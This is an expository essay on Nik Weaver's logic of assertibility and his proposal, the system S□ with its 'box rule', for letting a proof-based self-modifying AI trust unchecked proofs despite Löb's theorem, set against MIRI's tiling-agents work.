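# Nik Weaver on formal systems that trust their own reasoning

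## Nik Weaver and the problem of acting on unchecked proofs

Nik Weaver is a professor of mathematics at Washington University in St. Louis. In December 2013 he wrote *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a paper about machines that act only on formal proofs. Such a machine cannot rely on a proof it has not checked line by line, even when it knows that whoever found the proof reasons exactly as it does. Weaver got this problem from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, whose researchers wanted to know how an AI system could rewrite its own code many times and still have good reason to be confident in the result.

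Weaver did his graduate work at Harvard and Berkeley and received his doctorate in 1994. He works mainly in functional analysis, the study of infinite-dimensional spaces and the operators that act on them. He is best known for independence results in C*-algebra, which show that the usual axioms of set theory cannot settle certain questions about algebras of operators, and for his part in solving the Kadison–Singer problem, a 1959 question from the mathematics of quantum mechanics. Weaver restated that problem as one about splitting finite sets of vectors into balanced parts, and Adam Marcus, Daniel Spielman and Nikhil Srivastava proved that version in 2013.

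He has also written about truth and circularity since May 2009, beginning with *Constructive truth and circularity*. This work was in the foundations of logic and was not written with AI in mind. He told Luke Muehlhauser in the interview *Nik Weaver on Paradoxes of Rational Agency* (2014) that when he read a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff on self-modifying AI, he felt at once that his ideas about "assertibility" (roughly, having a perfect justification) should apply to it. MIRI held a workshop on the problem from 14 to 20 December 2013. Weaver attended only the first day, as a visitor, and MIRI recorded that he gave a tutorial on his paper.

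### Proof, soundness and Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of a fixed list of axioms and fixed rules for drawing conclusions. A proof in the system is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by one of the rules. Checking a proof takes no insight, so a computer can do it. The standard system for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms govern addition and multiplication and include the principle of induction: if 0 has some property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it.

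PA is about numbers, but Kurt Gödel found a way to use it to express statements about proofs. He assigned a code number to every sentence and every proof. Then "g is the code of a proof of A" becomes a relation between numbers, which we can test by calculation, just as we can test whether g is divisible by 7. For any system S that contains PA, we can write an arithmetical formula Prov(A), the provability predicate, which means "some number is the code of a proof of A in S".

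A system is sound if everything it proves is true. Written inside the system, soundness becomes the scheme

Prov(A) → A

For each sentence A, consider the statement "if A has a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), then A". Anyone who trusts PA accepts all of these statements without much thought, but PA can prove very few of them.

When A is the sentence 0 = 1, the instance is "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1." Since S can prove that 0 is not equal to 1, proving this instance would amount to proving that 0 = 1 has no proof, and therefore that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. The theorem, like everything below, concerns systems whose axioms a computer can list. Löb's theorem extends the point to every sentence. S can prove Prov(A) → A only if it already proves A, in which case the instance doesn't help.

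Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's in a few steps. Suppose S proves Prov(A) → A, and add "not A" to S as a new axiom. The enlarged system can then prove that A has no proof in S, which implies that adding "not A" to S cannot produce a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. This means that "not A" contradicts the axioms of S, so S proves A.

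A theory can prove Prov(A) without proving A. Take PA, add the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1", and call the result T. If PA is consistent, then so is T, because a contradiction in T would give us a proof in PA of PA's own consistency. T proves that 0 = 1 has a proof in T, since every proof in PA is also a proof in T, but T does not prove 0 = 1. For each particular number, T can verify by calculation that the number is not the code of such a proof, and T also proves that some number is. These results don't produce a contradiction, because a finite derivation cannot combine infinitely many calculations. If we gave T a rule for passing from Prov(A) to A, it would prove 0 = 1 and become inconsistent. We can see from outside that PA does not share T's defect, but PA cannot prove this about itself.

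Adding every instance of Prov(A) → A to S gives a stronger system that proves S sound. The new system does not prove itself sound, because Prov still refers to proofs in S. An axiom asserting the soundness of the whole system, including the axiom itself, would make the system inconsistent. Weaver had already used a case of this in 2009. Gödel's methods let us write a sentence B which means "PA together with B is consistent". This seemingly harmless sentence is false, because PA together with B proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

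### Tiling agents and the Löbian obstacle

These facts had long been familiar to logicians, but they became more pressing when Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, asked what they would mean for a machine that may act only on what it can prove. A tiling agent is one that decides in a way that leads it to approve building very similar agents with the same goals, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. The new agent may be a separate machine or the old one after it rewrites its own code. Suppose the first agent acts only after proving that the action will serve its goal, and it wants to build a successor that works the same way. It can prove that the successor will act only on proofs. To approve the project, it must also conclude that what the successor proves is true. If both reason in the same system S, this amounts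 to concluding that S is sound. Löb's theorem blocks this conclusion, which is the Löbian obstacle. The agent could give its successor a weaker system that it can prove sound, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

If each rewrite carried an independent 1 per cent chance of disaster, the total chance over a hundred rewrites would be about 63 per cent. A proof from true axioms adds no such risk at each step, which is why Yudkowsky thought that something like mathematical proof might suit this one task. He granted that the paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended it by analogy with chess, arguing that someone who cannot say how to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power has not yet understood the game.

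### Four paradoxes and one spaceship

Weaver begins with a simpler case than an agent building successors. An agent reasons in a system S that contains PA, and proving a sentence A permits it to take a certain action. In the example he gave Muehlhauser, the action is building a spaceship and A is the sentence "the ship will not blow up", so S must also contain some physics and engineering. In four situations, the agent intuitively should be free to build but is not. Weaver calls these situations paradoxes because they are so counterintuitive, though none is an outright contradiction.

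**Naturalistic trust.** The proof that the ship is safe is tedious, so the agent builds an assistant to look for it. The assistant reasons in S, and the agent has verified that it works correctly. When the assistant reports that it has proved A, the agent knows Prov(A) but not A, so it is not allowed to build the ship. It can only fetch the assistant's proof and check every line, although it already knows what the result will be.

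**Reflective trust.** Here the agent itself, rather than an assistant, proves that A has a proof. It may even have a procedure that is certain to write the proof out. But the proof may be astronomically long, even though the argument that it exists fills only a page. The agent again has Prov(A) but not A, and this time it cannot feasibly check the proof to get A, so, as Weaver puts it, the agent evidently "cannot even trust itself".

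Both cases suggest the same repair, which is to let the agent act on a proof of Prov(A) whenever it could act on a proof of A. This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because the agent still cannot deduce A from Prov(A). The designers have decided that knowing a proof exists is enough, so the assistant's report now suffices, as does the agent's own short argument. However, the rule requires S to be sound, not merely consistent. An agent that reasoned in the system T described above would prove Prov(0 = 1), and hence Prov(A) for every A, so the rule would let it build any ship. The rule does no harm for designers who are confident that S is sound, but it does not cover every case.

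**Reflectively coherent trust.** Suppose the licence depends on a general statement. Let A(n) mean "the ship does not blow up in its nth second of flight". The agent may build once it has proved A(n) for every n in a single sentence. It could happen that the agent can prove A(1), A(2), A(3) and so on, each by a separate calculation, and has no proof of the general statement. There is nothing worrying in that so far. Weaver compares the claim that the first n digits of π contain no run of a hundred 9s, which might be checkable for each n without there being any uniform reason for it. But now suppose the agent has proved more, namely

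for every n, Prov(A(n)).

It knows that there is a proof of the ship's safety for each second of the flight, but it cannot conclude from this that the ship is safe for every second.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether one could design S so that whenever it proves "for every n, Prov(A(n))", it also proves "for every n, A(n)". Weaver shows that no consistent system containing PA has this property, using an argument he credits to the logician Solomon Feferman. Let A(g) be the sentence "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1 in S". The following argument can be carried out inside S for an arbitrary number g. If g is not the code of such a proof, a finite calculation shows this, so S proves A(g). If g is the code of such a proof, S is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(g). A(g) has a proof in both cases, so S proves "for every g, Prov(A(g))". If S had the property, it would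 also prove "for every g, A(g)", which states that S is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent S cannot prove this.

The repair that worked for the assistant does not help here. It would let the agent act on Prov(for every n, A(n)), which requires one proof of the general statement, but the agent knows only that each instance has a proof. In the consistency example, S proves every instance but not the general statement, so a sound S will never prove that it has a proof of the general statement. More computing time would not help. In the earlier cases the missing proof existed and was only laborious to check or write out, whereas here there may be no proof to find. Weaver still thinks it reasonable to let the agent act. If it is right to rely on each of the proofs, it is hard to see what could go wrong with the ship.

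**Disjunctive trust.** In the last case the agent proves

A or Prov(A)

without being able to tell which. Weaver's illustration for Muehlhauser used the Riemann hypothesis, which was an open problem at the time. The question whether P equals NP, that is, whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve, will do instead. Imagine the agent has shown that if P and NP differ, the ship will not blow up, and that if they are equal, there exists a proof that the ship will not blow up. One or the other must hold. Under the repaired rule either half of the disjunction would license the launch if it stood alone. The agent can prove neither half, and so the ship stays on the ground.

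Cameron Freer, a logician who took part in the December workshop, suggested this version of the problem to Weaver. It does not depend on far-fetched engineering. Let A be the sentence "S is consistent". S proves "A or Prov(A)", because an inconsistent S would prove everything, including its own consistency. But if S is sound, it proves neither A nor Prov(A). Extending the licence to Prov(Prov(A)) and longer chains does not help, because a sound S does not prove those sentences either.

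### Other repairs that fail

One could try to cover all such combinations with a single licence that refers to itself. Gödel's methods allow a sentence B equivalent to "A, or B has a proof", and the agent could build whenever it proves B. But Prov(B) → B is then trivially provable, because Prov(B) is one of the two alternatives in B. By Löb's theorem, S therefore proves B, whatever A is. The agent could then build a ship without checking its design, even if the ship were certain to explode.

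A more respectable idea is to add a truth predicate to S, so that the agent can reason as we naturally do: either A is true, or A is provable and therefore true. But Weaver explains that a truth predicate which applies to sentences containing that same predicate leads to the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). If it applies only to sentences of the original system, the agent can trust proofs in that system but not proofs that use the new predicate, and those may be the ones it needs. Partial truth predicates like Saul Kripke's, which apply to some sentences about truth and not others, don't solve the problem either, because Löb's theorem also holds for the enlarged system.

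Finally, one might tell the agent to ignore the provability predicate when it looks for a licence. On this rule, if A licenses an action, so does any sentence that turns into A once we delete every "Prov" from it. "A or Prov(A)" becomes "A or A", which is just A, and "for every n, Prov(A(n))" becomes "for every n, A(n)". Both of the stubborn cases seem to disappear. But deletion can turn a truth into a falsehood. Write Con(PA) for the statement that PA is consistent. PA proves Gödel's theorem about itself in the form

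Prov(Con(PA)) → Prov(0 = 1),

which means that if PA proves its own consistency, then it is inconsistent. Remove the two predicates and what remains is Con(PA) → 0 = 1, or in other words "PA is inconsistent". An agent with orders to scrap the ship's navigation software if arithmetic ever proved inconsistent would scrap it at once, on the strength of a perfectly correct theorem.

The agent therefore needs to be able to infer more than Prov(A) allows, and it needs a principle that keeps it from inferring falsehoods. Weaver looked for that principle in assertibility, a notion he was already working on when he first heard of the spaceship problem.

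## Assertibility: a notion of proof that can apply to itself

A sentence is assertible if we can affirm it on logically conclusive grounds. Weaver gave this definition in a 2015 talk, *A consistent formal system which verifies its own consistency*, and used the statement that there are infinitely many prime numbers as an example. In mathematics, the grounds are a proof in the informal sense, an argument that compels anyone who follows it to accept the conclusion.

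Assertibility cannot be defined as provability in one strong formal system, though that would be simpler. Weaver (2010), in *Intuitionism and the liar paradox*, explains why, using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. If we do not know that the axioms are valid, we need not accept what we derive from them. If we do know it, we can conclude that ZFC is consistent, which ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent. The same dilemma arises for any other system.

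Assertibility also differs from truth. The statement "there are infinitely many primes" is about numbers, but calling it assertible is a claim about arguments. The logician Alfred Tarski held that a truth predicate T should satisfy T(A) ↔ A for every sentence A of a language. For example, "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. Each instance is easy to write down, but Weaver pointed out in *The liar paradox is a real problem* (2017) that saying all the instances hold means saying they are all true, which uses the notion we were trying to define. We can instead say that every instance is assertible. Weaver therefore took assertibility to be the universal notion and thought that truth could be defined only for one limited language at a time.

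### The laws of 2013

□A means "A is assertible". Like Prov, the symbol □ applies to the code number of a sentence, and that sentence may itself contain □. Weaver's 2013 paper on rational agency gives six laws for □.

| Law | In words |
|---|---|
| □(A and B) ↔ (□A and □B) | "A and B" is assertible exactly when both parts are |
| □(A or B) ↔ (□A or □B) | "A or B" is assertible exactly when at least one part is |
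| □(for every n, A(n)) ↔ for every n, □A(n) | A general statement is assertible exactly when all its instances are |
| (for some n, □A(n)) → □(for some n, A(n)) | If some instance is assertible, so is the statement that there is one |
| □(A → B) → (□A → □B) | If an implication and its premise are assertible, so is its conclusion |
| A → □A | Capture: if A, then A is assertible |

Weaver (2011), in *The semantic conception of proof*, derived such laws from an account of what it takes to prove each kind of sentence. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part, and a proof of "A or B" is a proof of one of them. A proof of "for some n, A(n)" picks out a number and proves A of it. The law for "some" holds in only one direction. Even if we have shown that an argument p proves "for some n, A(n)", we would have to rely on p being sound to extract the number, and we have no general guarantee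 of that.

The law for "every" took more work. Constructive mathematicians traditionally describe a proof of "for every n, A(n)" as a procedure that produces a proof of A(n) for each n. Weaver objected that this description would count a trivial computer program as a proof of Fermat's last theorem. The program accepts any positive whole numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, works out aⁿ + bⁿ and cⁿ, and prints a check that they differ. It always succeeds because the theorem is true. Weaver instead requires a single argument that covers every case. We can combine separate proofs for each number into such an argument if we allow infinitely long proofs. The right-to-left half of the 2013 law therefore depends on idealised proofs that no person or machine could write out.

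On this account, capture is valid because a proof must be recognisable as a proof. If nobody could ever see that an argument establishes A, it isn't a proof of A in Weaver's sense. So anyone who has a proof of A also has a proof that A is provable.

### Why release and excluded middle are missing

The converse of capture, □A → A, is called release. The natural way to prove it constructively is circular, even though release looks even more obvious than capture, since a perfect justification for A ought to guarantee A. A constructive proof of release requires a way to turn any proof of □A into a proof of A. A proof of □A identifies some argument p and shows that p proves A, so the natural method is to use p as the proof of A. That works only if all such proofs are right about p, including proofs that themselves use release. The sentence "PA together with this sentence is consistent" is circular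 in the same way, and it is false.

Once we have proved □A, we can accept A, because this relies only on that proof. Weaver therefore allows release as a rule of deduction in several of his systems. A rule applies only to what we have already proved, while a law can also be used on something we have merely supposed.

Readers of the 2009 paper objected that every rule of logic is circular in this way, since a proof of A may already have used the rule "from A, infer A or B". Weaver responded by replacing "proof" with a nonsense word, "wixle". Anyone who has a wixle of A has a wixle of at least one of A and B, whatever a wixle may be. By contrast, the usual defence of the principle that anything follows from 0 = 1 relies on there being no proof of 0 = 1, and we cannot say there is no wixle of 0 = 1 without knowing something about wixles. Release fails similarly, because its defence needs proofs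 to be reliable.

The laws also use intuitionistic logic, which does not assume the law of excluded middle, "A or not A", for every sentence. "Not A" means that A implies 0 = 1, and refuting "not A" does not establish A. Weaver keeps excluded middle for ordinary arithmetic but not for sentences containing □, because there may be no fact about whether an argument is valid when arguments refer to one another. *Truth and the liar paradox* (Weaver 2011) gives an example. Let A be "p is not a proof of this sentence", and let p be the argument "by inspection, this is not a proof of A". If p proved A, a falsehood would be provable, so presumably p does not prove A. But if we could always settle such questions by inspection, p would be a correct argument for A after all.

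Capture and excluded middle together imply that every arithmetical sentence is either assertible or has an assertible negation. For any such sentence A, excluded middle gives "A or not A", and capture turns this into "□A or □(not A)". The conclusion is plausible only if infinitely long proofs count, because such a proof can go through all the numbers one by one.

### The sentence that denies its own assertibility

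Gödel's methods allow a sentence L equivalent to "L is not assertible", or not □L. The laws lead to the following conclusions.

1. Suppose L. Then, by the definition of L, not □L.
2. Capture applied to L gives □L.
3. These contradict each other, so L implies 0 = 1. We have proved "not L".
4. Since L is equivalent to "not □L", "not L" is equivalent to "not not □L". L is not not assertible.
5. Capture applied to "not L" gives □(L → 0 = 1), and the law for implication then gives □L → □(0 = 1).

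In classical logic, we could cancel the two negations in step 4 and conclude that L is assertible, and therefore that 0 = 1 is too. Intuitionistic logic does not allow this cancellation, so no contradiction follows.

If we add release, we get a contradiction. Step 5 takes us from □L to □(0 = 1), and release takes us from there to 0 = 1. So □L is impossible, which contradicts step 4. We needed release only for the sentence 0 = 1.

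Weaver (2025), in *A formal system for reasoning about assertibility, truth, and meaningfulness*, gives a version of the argument that traces the problem to release rather than capture, even though steps 2 and 5 use capture. By release, □L implies L. Since L is the sentence "not □L", □L implies its own negation. This proves "not □L", which is L. We have now proved L, so L is assertible, which contradicts "not □L". The argument uses capture only for a sentence we have already proved, and that use is hard to dispute.

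Excluded middle causes a different problem, because it would force us to accept that 0 = 1 is assertible. It implies that either □L or not □L. If □L, then step 5 gives □(0 = 1). If not □L, then step 4 gives a contradiction, so 0 = 1, and capture again gives □(0 = 1).

Even without these additions, the theory has an awkward consequence. Suppose 0 = 1 is not assertible. By step 5, L is not assertible either, which step 4 rules out. The supposition is therefore contradictory, and we have proved

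not not □(0 = 1).

Weaver had already derived this in 2009, and concluded that our only hope of reasoning consistently is to avoid principles that would let us deduce that our reasoning is consistent. He now explains the formula as meaning that we cannot rule out a rationally compelling proof of a falsehood. The formula is stronger than that explanation suggests, because the theory refutes the statement that there is no such proof. In *Truth and meaningfulness* (2025), Weaver accepts that a compelling proof of 0 = 1 would be outrageous, but adds that "'outrageous' does not entail 'false'". We keep adopting new axioms, and nothing outside mathematics guarantees that they will remain consistent.

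### From the 2009 system to the 2025 one

Weaver's 2009 system, HT, was weaker than the later ones. It used minimal logic, which drops even the principle that anything follows from a contradiction, and its law for "or" went only from "□A or □B" to □(A or B). Weaver showed that HT does not prove □(0 = 1). In 2011 he adopted the two-way law for "or" and applied the same approach to Russell's paradox, which asks whether the set of all sets that are not members of themselves is a member of itself. His *Reasoning about constructive concepts* (2011) contains a consistent system in which one can discuss the concept "concept that provably does not fall under itself". Gottlob Frege had hoped to base mathematics on a pure logic of concepts, but Weaver found his own system very weak for that purpose and called the result disappointing.

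The book *Truth and Assertibility* followed in 2015. According to the publisher's description, it uses an assertibility predicate to repair both Tarski's definition of truth and Frege's system, which Russell's paradox had shown to be inconsistent. A second book, *Constructive Countablism*, came out in 2025, and Weaver condensed its account of truth in *Truth and meaningfulness* that July.

Weaver's main change is to add a separate predicate for meaningfulness, which lets him restore a truth predicate that applies to sentences about truth. If A is meaningful, "T(A) ↔ A" is assertible. If A is not meaningful, "A is not true" is assertible. A compound sentence is meaningful exactly when its parts are, and everything assertible is meaningful. Statements that something is assertible are always meaningful, so L is meaningful.

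The classical liar sentence, "this sentence is not true", behaves much like L. If it is meaningful, Tarski's condition makes a contradiction assertible, and hence 0 = 1. If it is not meaningful, then it is assertible that it is not true. But this is the liar sentence itself, so the sentence is assertible and therefore meaningful. It follows that the liar sentence is not not meaningful. Whether it is true depends on which half of the definition of truth applies, and Weaver thinks we cannot sensibly ask whether it is true until we know which half that is.

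In October 2025 Weaver put these ideas into a formal system called ATM, for assertibility, truth and meaningfulness. It has no numbers and no quantifiers ("every" and "some"), and its sentences are only about the three properties. To prove it consistent, he builds up a collection of rejected sentences, starting with 0 = 1. He rejects "A and B" once he has rejected either part, "A or B" once he has rejected both, and A → B if he has rejected B but not A. At the next level he rejects □A for every A rejected so far, and he repeats this without end. (Sentences that refer to truth circularly need an extra clause.) He then checks that no axiom is ever rejected and that the rules of deduction never lead from unrejected sentences to a rejected one, so 0 = 1 cannot be a theorem.

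L shows why the method works where ordinary truth values would not. "Not □L" means □L → 0 = 1, and Weaver rejects it at the start, when he has rejected 0 = 1 but not yet □L. Since "not □L" is L itself, he rejects □L at the next level. He therefore rejects both □L and its negation, whereas classically one of them would have to be true.

The lists of laws have changed as follows. Some of the 2025 entries are consequences of the axioms rather than axioms themselves.

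| Law | 2013 | July 2025 | October 2025 (ATM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | both directions | both directions | both directions |
| "or" | both directions | only from the parts to the whole, if both parts are meaningful | same as July |
| "every" | both directions | both directions, if the range is a set | no quantifiers |
| "some" | one direction | one direction | no quantifiers |
| "implies" | one direction | one direction | one direction |
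| Capture | every sentence | meaningful sentences | meaningful sentences |
| Release | absent | a rule in special settings | a rule, but dispensable |

The law dropped from both later lists is the step from □(A or B) to "□A or □B". It came from the 2011 definition of a proof of "A or B" as a proof of one of the two. In 2025 Weaver starts instead from the idea of being rationally compelled to affirm a sentence, and his new axioms do not use that definition.

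His defence of capture has changed too. He now says that it "might be defensible" on the basis of the philosopher Michael Dummett's principle K, which holds that if a statement is true, it must be possible in principle to know that it is. Alternatively, one can think of the mathematical universe as something we make explicit by adopting stronger and stronger axioms, so that no statement is true until we have adopted axioms that prove it. Anyone who thinks that some facts about numbers cannot possibly be justified will reject both defences.

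### Objections

Weaver's 2015 book, *Truth and Assertibility*, seems to have attracted little published discussion. *Monatshefte für Mathematik* published a review in 2018, and the book's entry on PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, listed no citations in February 2025. Weaver complained in 2017 that readers gave up after the first few pages, which discuss the liar paradox, because they thought the liar sentence was meaningless. He replied that calling it meaningless does not resolve the paradox. Suppose we say that the liar sentence is meaningless and therefore not true, and we refer to the sentence by quoting it. We can replace the quotation with a description of how to construct the sentence, chosen so that our statement that it is not true becomes the liar sentence itself. A correct statement would then have become meaningless merely because we used another name for the same string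 of symbols.

A more direct objection is that "perfect rational justification" is too vague to reason about. Weaver thought the best answer was to write down axioms for it. He had also argued in 2010 that without an informal notion of validity, Euclid's proof about the primes would be only a correct sequence of moves in a formal game. This is a good reason to think we need such a notion, but it does not show that the notion obeys capture or extends to infinite proofs. The axioms alone don't determine what □ means. Weaver observed that, without the release rule, they all hold even if □ is a property that every sentence has, including 0 = 1, so he also proves that □(0 = 1) is not a theorem.

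One can also object that without release, the law that □A implies A, it is unclear why anyone should care that A is assertible. Weaver answered in 2009 that as long as we reason correctly, we can prove A exactly when we can prove □A. We just cannot adopt this as a general law, and the theory does not let us prove that our reasoning is correct. An agent that has proved □A therefore still cannot derive A by a general law, and its designers have to decide whether □A is a good enough reason to act.

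## A system that affirms its own soundness, and the rule for acting on it

Weaver's solution adds an assertibility predicate to the agent's formal system, which lets the agent prove that all its theorems are assertible. It also changes the agent's instructions so that assertibility is enough to act on.

### Building S□

Take a system S in the language of arithmetic that contains PA and whose axioms a computer can list. Weaver adds the symbol □ to the language and calls the new system S□. Its main axioms are:

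- the axioms of S;
- the axioms of logic and the principle of induction, which now also apply to sentences containing □;
- the six laws for □, including capture (A → □A).

The logic is intuitionistic, but the axioms of S include excluded middle for arithmetical sentences. Weaver sets up the logic so that its only rule of deduction is modus ponens, which takes us from A and A → B to B.

There is one more axiom. Let Ax(g) be an arithmetical formula that means "g is the code of a main axiom". The jump axiom is

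for every g, Ax(g) → □(g),

or in words, "every main axiom is assertible". Capture already gives this for each axiom separately, since S□ proves the axiom A and capture turns A into □A. But there are infinitely many main axioms, and a finite proof can only deal with finitely many of them one at a time. The jump axiom covers them all in a single sentence. It is not itself a main axiom, so it does not vouch for itself.

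### The proof that every theorem is assertible

Weaver's Theorem 3.1 states that S□ proves two things about itself. The first, which he calls assertible soundness, is that every theorem of S□ is assertible. The second, assertible consistency, is that the sentence "S□ is consistent" is assertible. The argument for soundness can be carried out inside S□:

1. Every axiom is assertible. The jump axiom says so for the main axioms, and capture, applied to the jump axiom, gives the same result for the jump axiom itself.
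2. Take any proof in S□ and go through it line by line, supposing that every line so far is assertible. If the next line is an axiom, step 1 applies. Otherwise it is a sentence B that follows from two earlier lines, A and A → B. Both are assertible, so the law for implication makes B assertible.
3. By induction, every line of the proof is assertible, including the last, which is the theorem.

Weaver's version of modus ponens also covers sentences that begin with "for every n". For these, he uses the law for "every" to move the quantifier outside the box, applies the law for implication to each n, and moves the quantifier back inside. Step 3 is an induction on the statement "this line is assertible", which is why S□ needs induction for sentences containing □.

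The consistency of S□ follows from Feferman's argument, which Weaver had used to show that reflective coherence is impossible. Applied to S□, the argument shows that for every g, the sentence "g is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1" has a proof. By soundness, each of these sentences is assertible. The law for "every" then makes it assertible that no g is the code of a proof of 0 = 1, which means that S□ is consistent.

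Neither result conflicts with Gödel or Löb. Gödel's theorem prevents a consistent S□ from proving Con(S□), the statement of its own consistency, but S□ proves only □Con(S□) and has no law for removing the box. Löb's theorem allows S□ to prove Prov(A) → A only when it already proves A. What S□ proves for every A is

Prov(A) → □A.

If we added release (□A → A) to the main axioms, the proof of Theorem 3.1 would still work, and the enlarged system would prove Prov(A) → A for every A. By Löb's theorem, it would then prove every sentence, including 0 = 1. This argument for leaving out release does not depend on the sentence that denies its own assertibility.

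Andre Kornell, a mathematician who discussed these questions with Weaver, found a different way around Gödel's theorem. His paper *On sequents of Σ formulas* (2017) gives up general negation and implication, which allows a predicate for truth instead of mere assertibility. Some of the resulting theories prove that each of their own inferences leads from truths to truths. They still do not prove themselves consistent, because they lack the induction rule needed to combine these steps. They have a separate proof for each number n that no n-line derivation ends in a falsehood, but no single proof for all n. S□ has the induction rule and can make the general statement, but only about assertibility.

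### Why soundness matters

The laws for □ and the jump axiom all hold even if every sentence counts as assertible, so S□ is consistent if S is. But this argument does not rule out that S□ proves □(0 = 1), in which case an agent that acts on assertibility would be free to do anything.

Theorem 3.2 rules this out under a stronger assumption. If S is sound and A is a false sentence of arithmetic, then S□ does not prove A, □A, □□A, or A with any other number of boxes in front.

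In the proof, Weaver rejects sentences in stages, as he later did for ATM, his 2025 system. At stage 0 he rejects false equations between numbers, but no sentence of the form □A. At each later stage he rejects □A if he rejected A by the previous stage. He treats "and", "or" and "implies" as in ATM. He rejects "for every n, A(n)" if he has rejected at least one instance, and "for some n, A(n)" only if he has rejected every instance. At stage 0 he therefore rejects exactly the false sentences of arithmetic. If A is one of them, he rejects □A at stage 1, □□A at stage 2, and so on.

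As with ATM, it remains to check the axioms and the rule of deduction. Capture would fail only at a stage where he had rejected □A but not A. There is no such stage, because he rejects □A only after rejecting A, and a rejected sentence stays rejected. Release would fail at once, since at stage 0 he has rejected 0 = 1 but not □(0 = 1). The axioms of S pass only if they are true, so this step of the proof requires S to be sound.

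Weaver shows by example that consistency is not enough. Let S be T, the system from the discussion of Löb's theorem that consists of PA and the false axiom "PA proves 0 = 1". Like T, S□ proves Prov(0 = 1), so by Theorem 3.1 it proves □(0 = 1). Everything follows from 0 = 1, so S□ also proves □A for every A.

### The box rule

The second part of Weaver's solution is an instruction to the agent, which he calls the box rule. If a sentence A licenses an action, so does □A. The rule applies repeatedly, so □□A, □□□A and so on license the same action. The agent and its assistant now both reason in S□, and Prov refers to proofs in S□. The rule resolves the four paradoxes as follows.

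| Paradox | What the agent has proved | How it gets a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalistic trust | Prov(A), from the assistant's report | □A, by Theorem 3.1 |
| Reflective trust | Prov(A), from its own short argument | □A, by Theorem 3.1 |
| Reflectively coherent trust | for every n, Prov(A(n)) | for every n, □A(n), by Theorem 3.1; then □(for every n, A(n)), by the law for "every" |
| Disjunctive trust | A or Prov(A) | A or □A, by Theorem 3.1; then □A in either case, by capture |

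The third case depends most on how we understand assertibility, because it uses the half of the law for "every" that relies on infinitely long proofs. Someone who accepts only finite proofs has no reason to accept this step. But none of the four solutions needs the law that takes □(A or B) to "□A or □B", which Weaver dropped in 2025. In July of that year, he restated the result that PA with an assertibility predicate proves itself assertibly sound and assertibly consistent, and cited his 2015 book for the proofs.

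Weaver also asks whether the rule licenses too much. Ignoring the provability predicate had failed because it made a falsehood of the theorem

Prov(Con(PA)) → Prov(0 = 1),

where Prov refers to proofs in PA. Weaver gives two reasons why the box rule does not do this. We can pass from Prov(A) to □A but not back, so we cannot replace Prov with □ in the premise of an implication. And even if we had □A → □B, no law would let us conclude □(A → B).

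The first restriction is essential. S□ proves that the consistency of PA is assertible, because its own consistency is assertible and implies that of PA. If we could replace both predicates in the theorem with boxes, we would get □Con(PA) → □(0 = 1), and therefore □(0 = 1). Theorem 3.2 answers Weaver's question more generally. When S is sound, the agent cannot prove □A for any false arithmetical A, so the box rule cannot lead it to act on one.

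### How far the guarantee reaches

This guarantee depends on Theorem 3.2's assumption that S is sound. The agent cannot prove this, so its designers need other grounds for believing it. Few mathematicians doubt that PA is sound, but the assumption becomes more demanding as S gets stronger. Weaver thought that a version of the theorem should hold for ZFC if there are inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist unless it is inconsistent. To justify an agent that reasons in ZFC, its designers would therefore have to assume more than ZFC.

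The agent does not come to believe A, either, but it can still reason inside the box. If it has proved □A and also A → C, capture and the law for implication give it □C, so it can use the assistant's lemmas in a longer argument and act on the result. But it cannot prove that it will never find an equally good licence to do the opposite. That would require showing that □A and □(not A) cannot both hold, which S□ cannot prove if it is consistent, because S□ refutes the statement that 0 = 1 is not assertible. The designers can rule out such a conflict for arithmetical sentences if S is sound, but the agent has to act without that assurance.

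Moving from arithmetic to spaceships raises a larger problem. Weaver treated arithmetic as a convenient setting and expected that one could add an assertibility predicate to many other systems. But a system that can prove a ship safe needs axioms about metal, fuel and the agent's own sensors, and its soundness depends on whether those axioms are true. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bill Hibbard argues that an agent can prove theorems of PA without observation, but that its proofs about the environment depend on probabilities it has assumed in advance and so are no more reliable than statistical calculations. If an engineering axiom is false, any agent that acts on proofs may prove outright that a dangerous ship is safe, whether or not it uses the box rule. The rule removes only the extra doubt about whether an unchecked proof is as good as a checked one.

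Some later research has moved away from proofs for a related reason. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) cite Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. They study when agents that choose the action with the best expected outcome would not want to modify themselves.

### Fallenstein's thesis advisors

At the December 2013 workshop, Weaver's audience raised a different kind of objection, concerning a simpler rule that Weaver thought insufficient. Under this rule, the agent may take an action if it has proved that the action is safe, or that its safety is provable, or that it is provable that its safety is provable, and so on. Benja Fallenstein, who worked with MIRI on the Löbian obstacle, discussed the rule in *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post from the first day of the workshop.

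Suppose the agent finds a theorem prover that displays a sentence A whenever it has any of these grounds for A. When A appears on the screen, the agent can prove that the prover has a proof of A with some number of layers of "it is provable that" in front of it, but it does not know the number. The rule lets the agent act when it knows the specific number of layers, but not when it knows only that there is one. If the screen showed the number next to A, the agent could act. Without it, the agent still cannot trust a machine that reasons and accepts results just as it does. Fallenstein and Yudkowsky both had this reaction.

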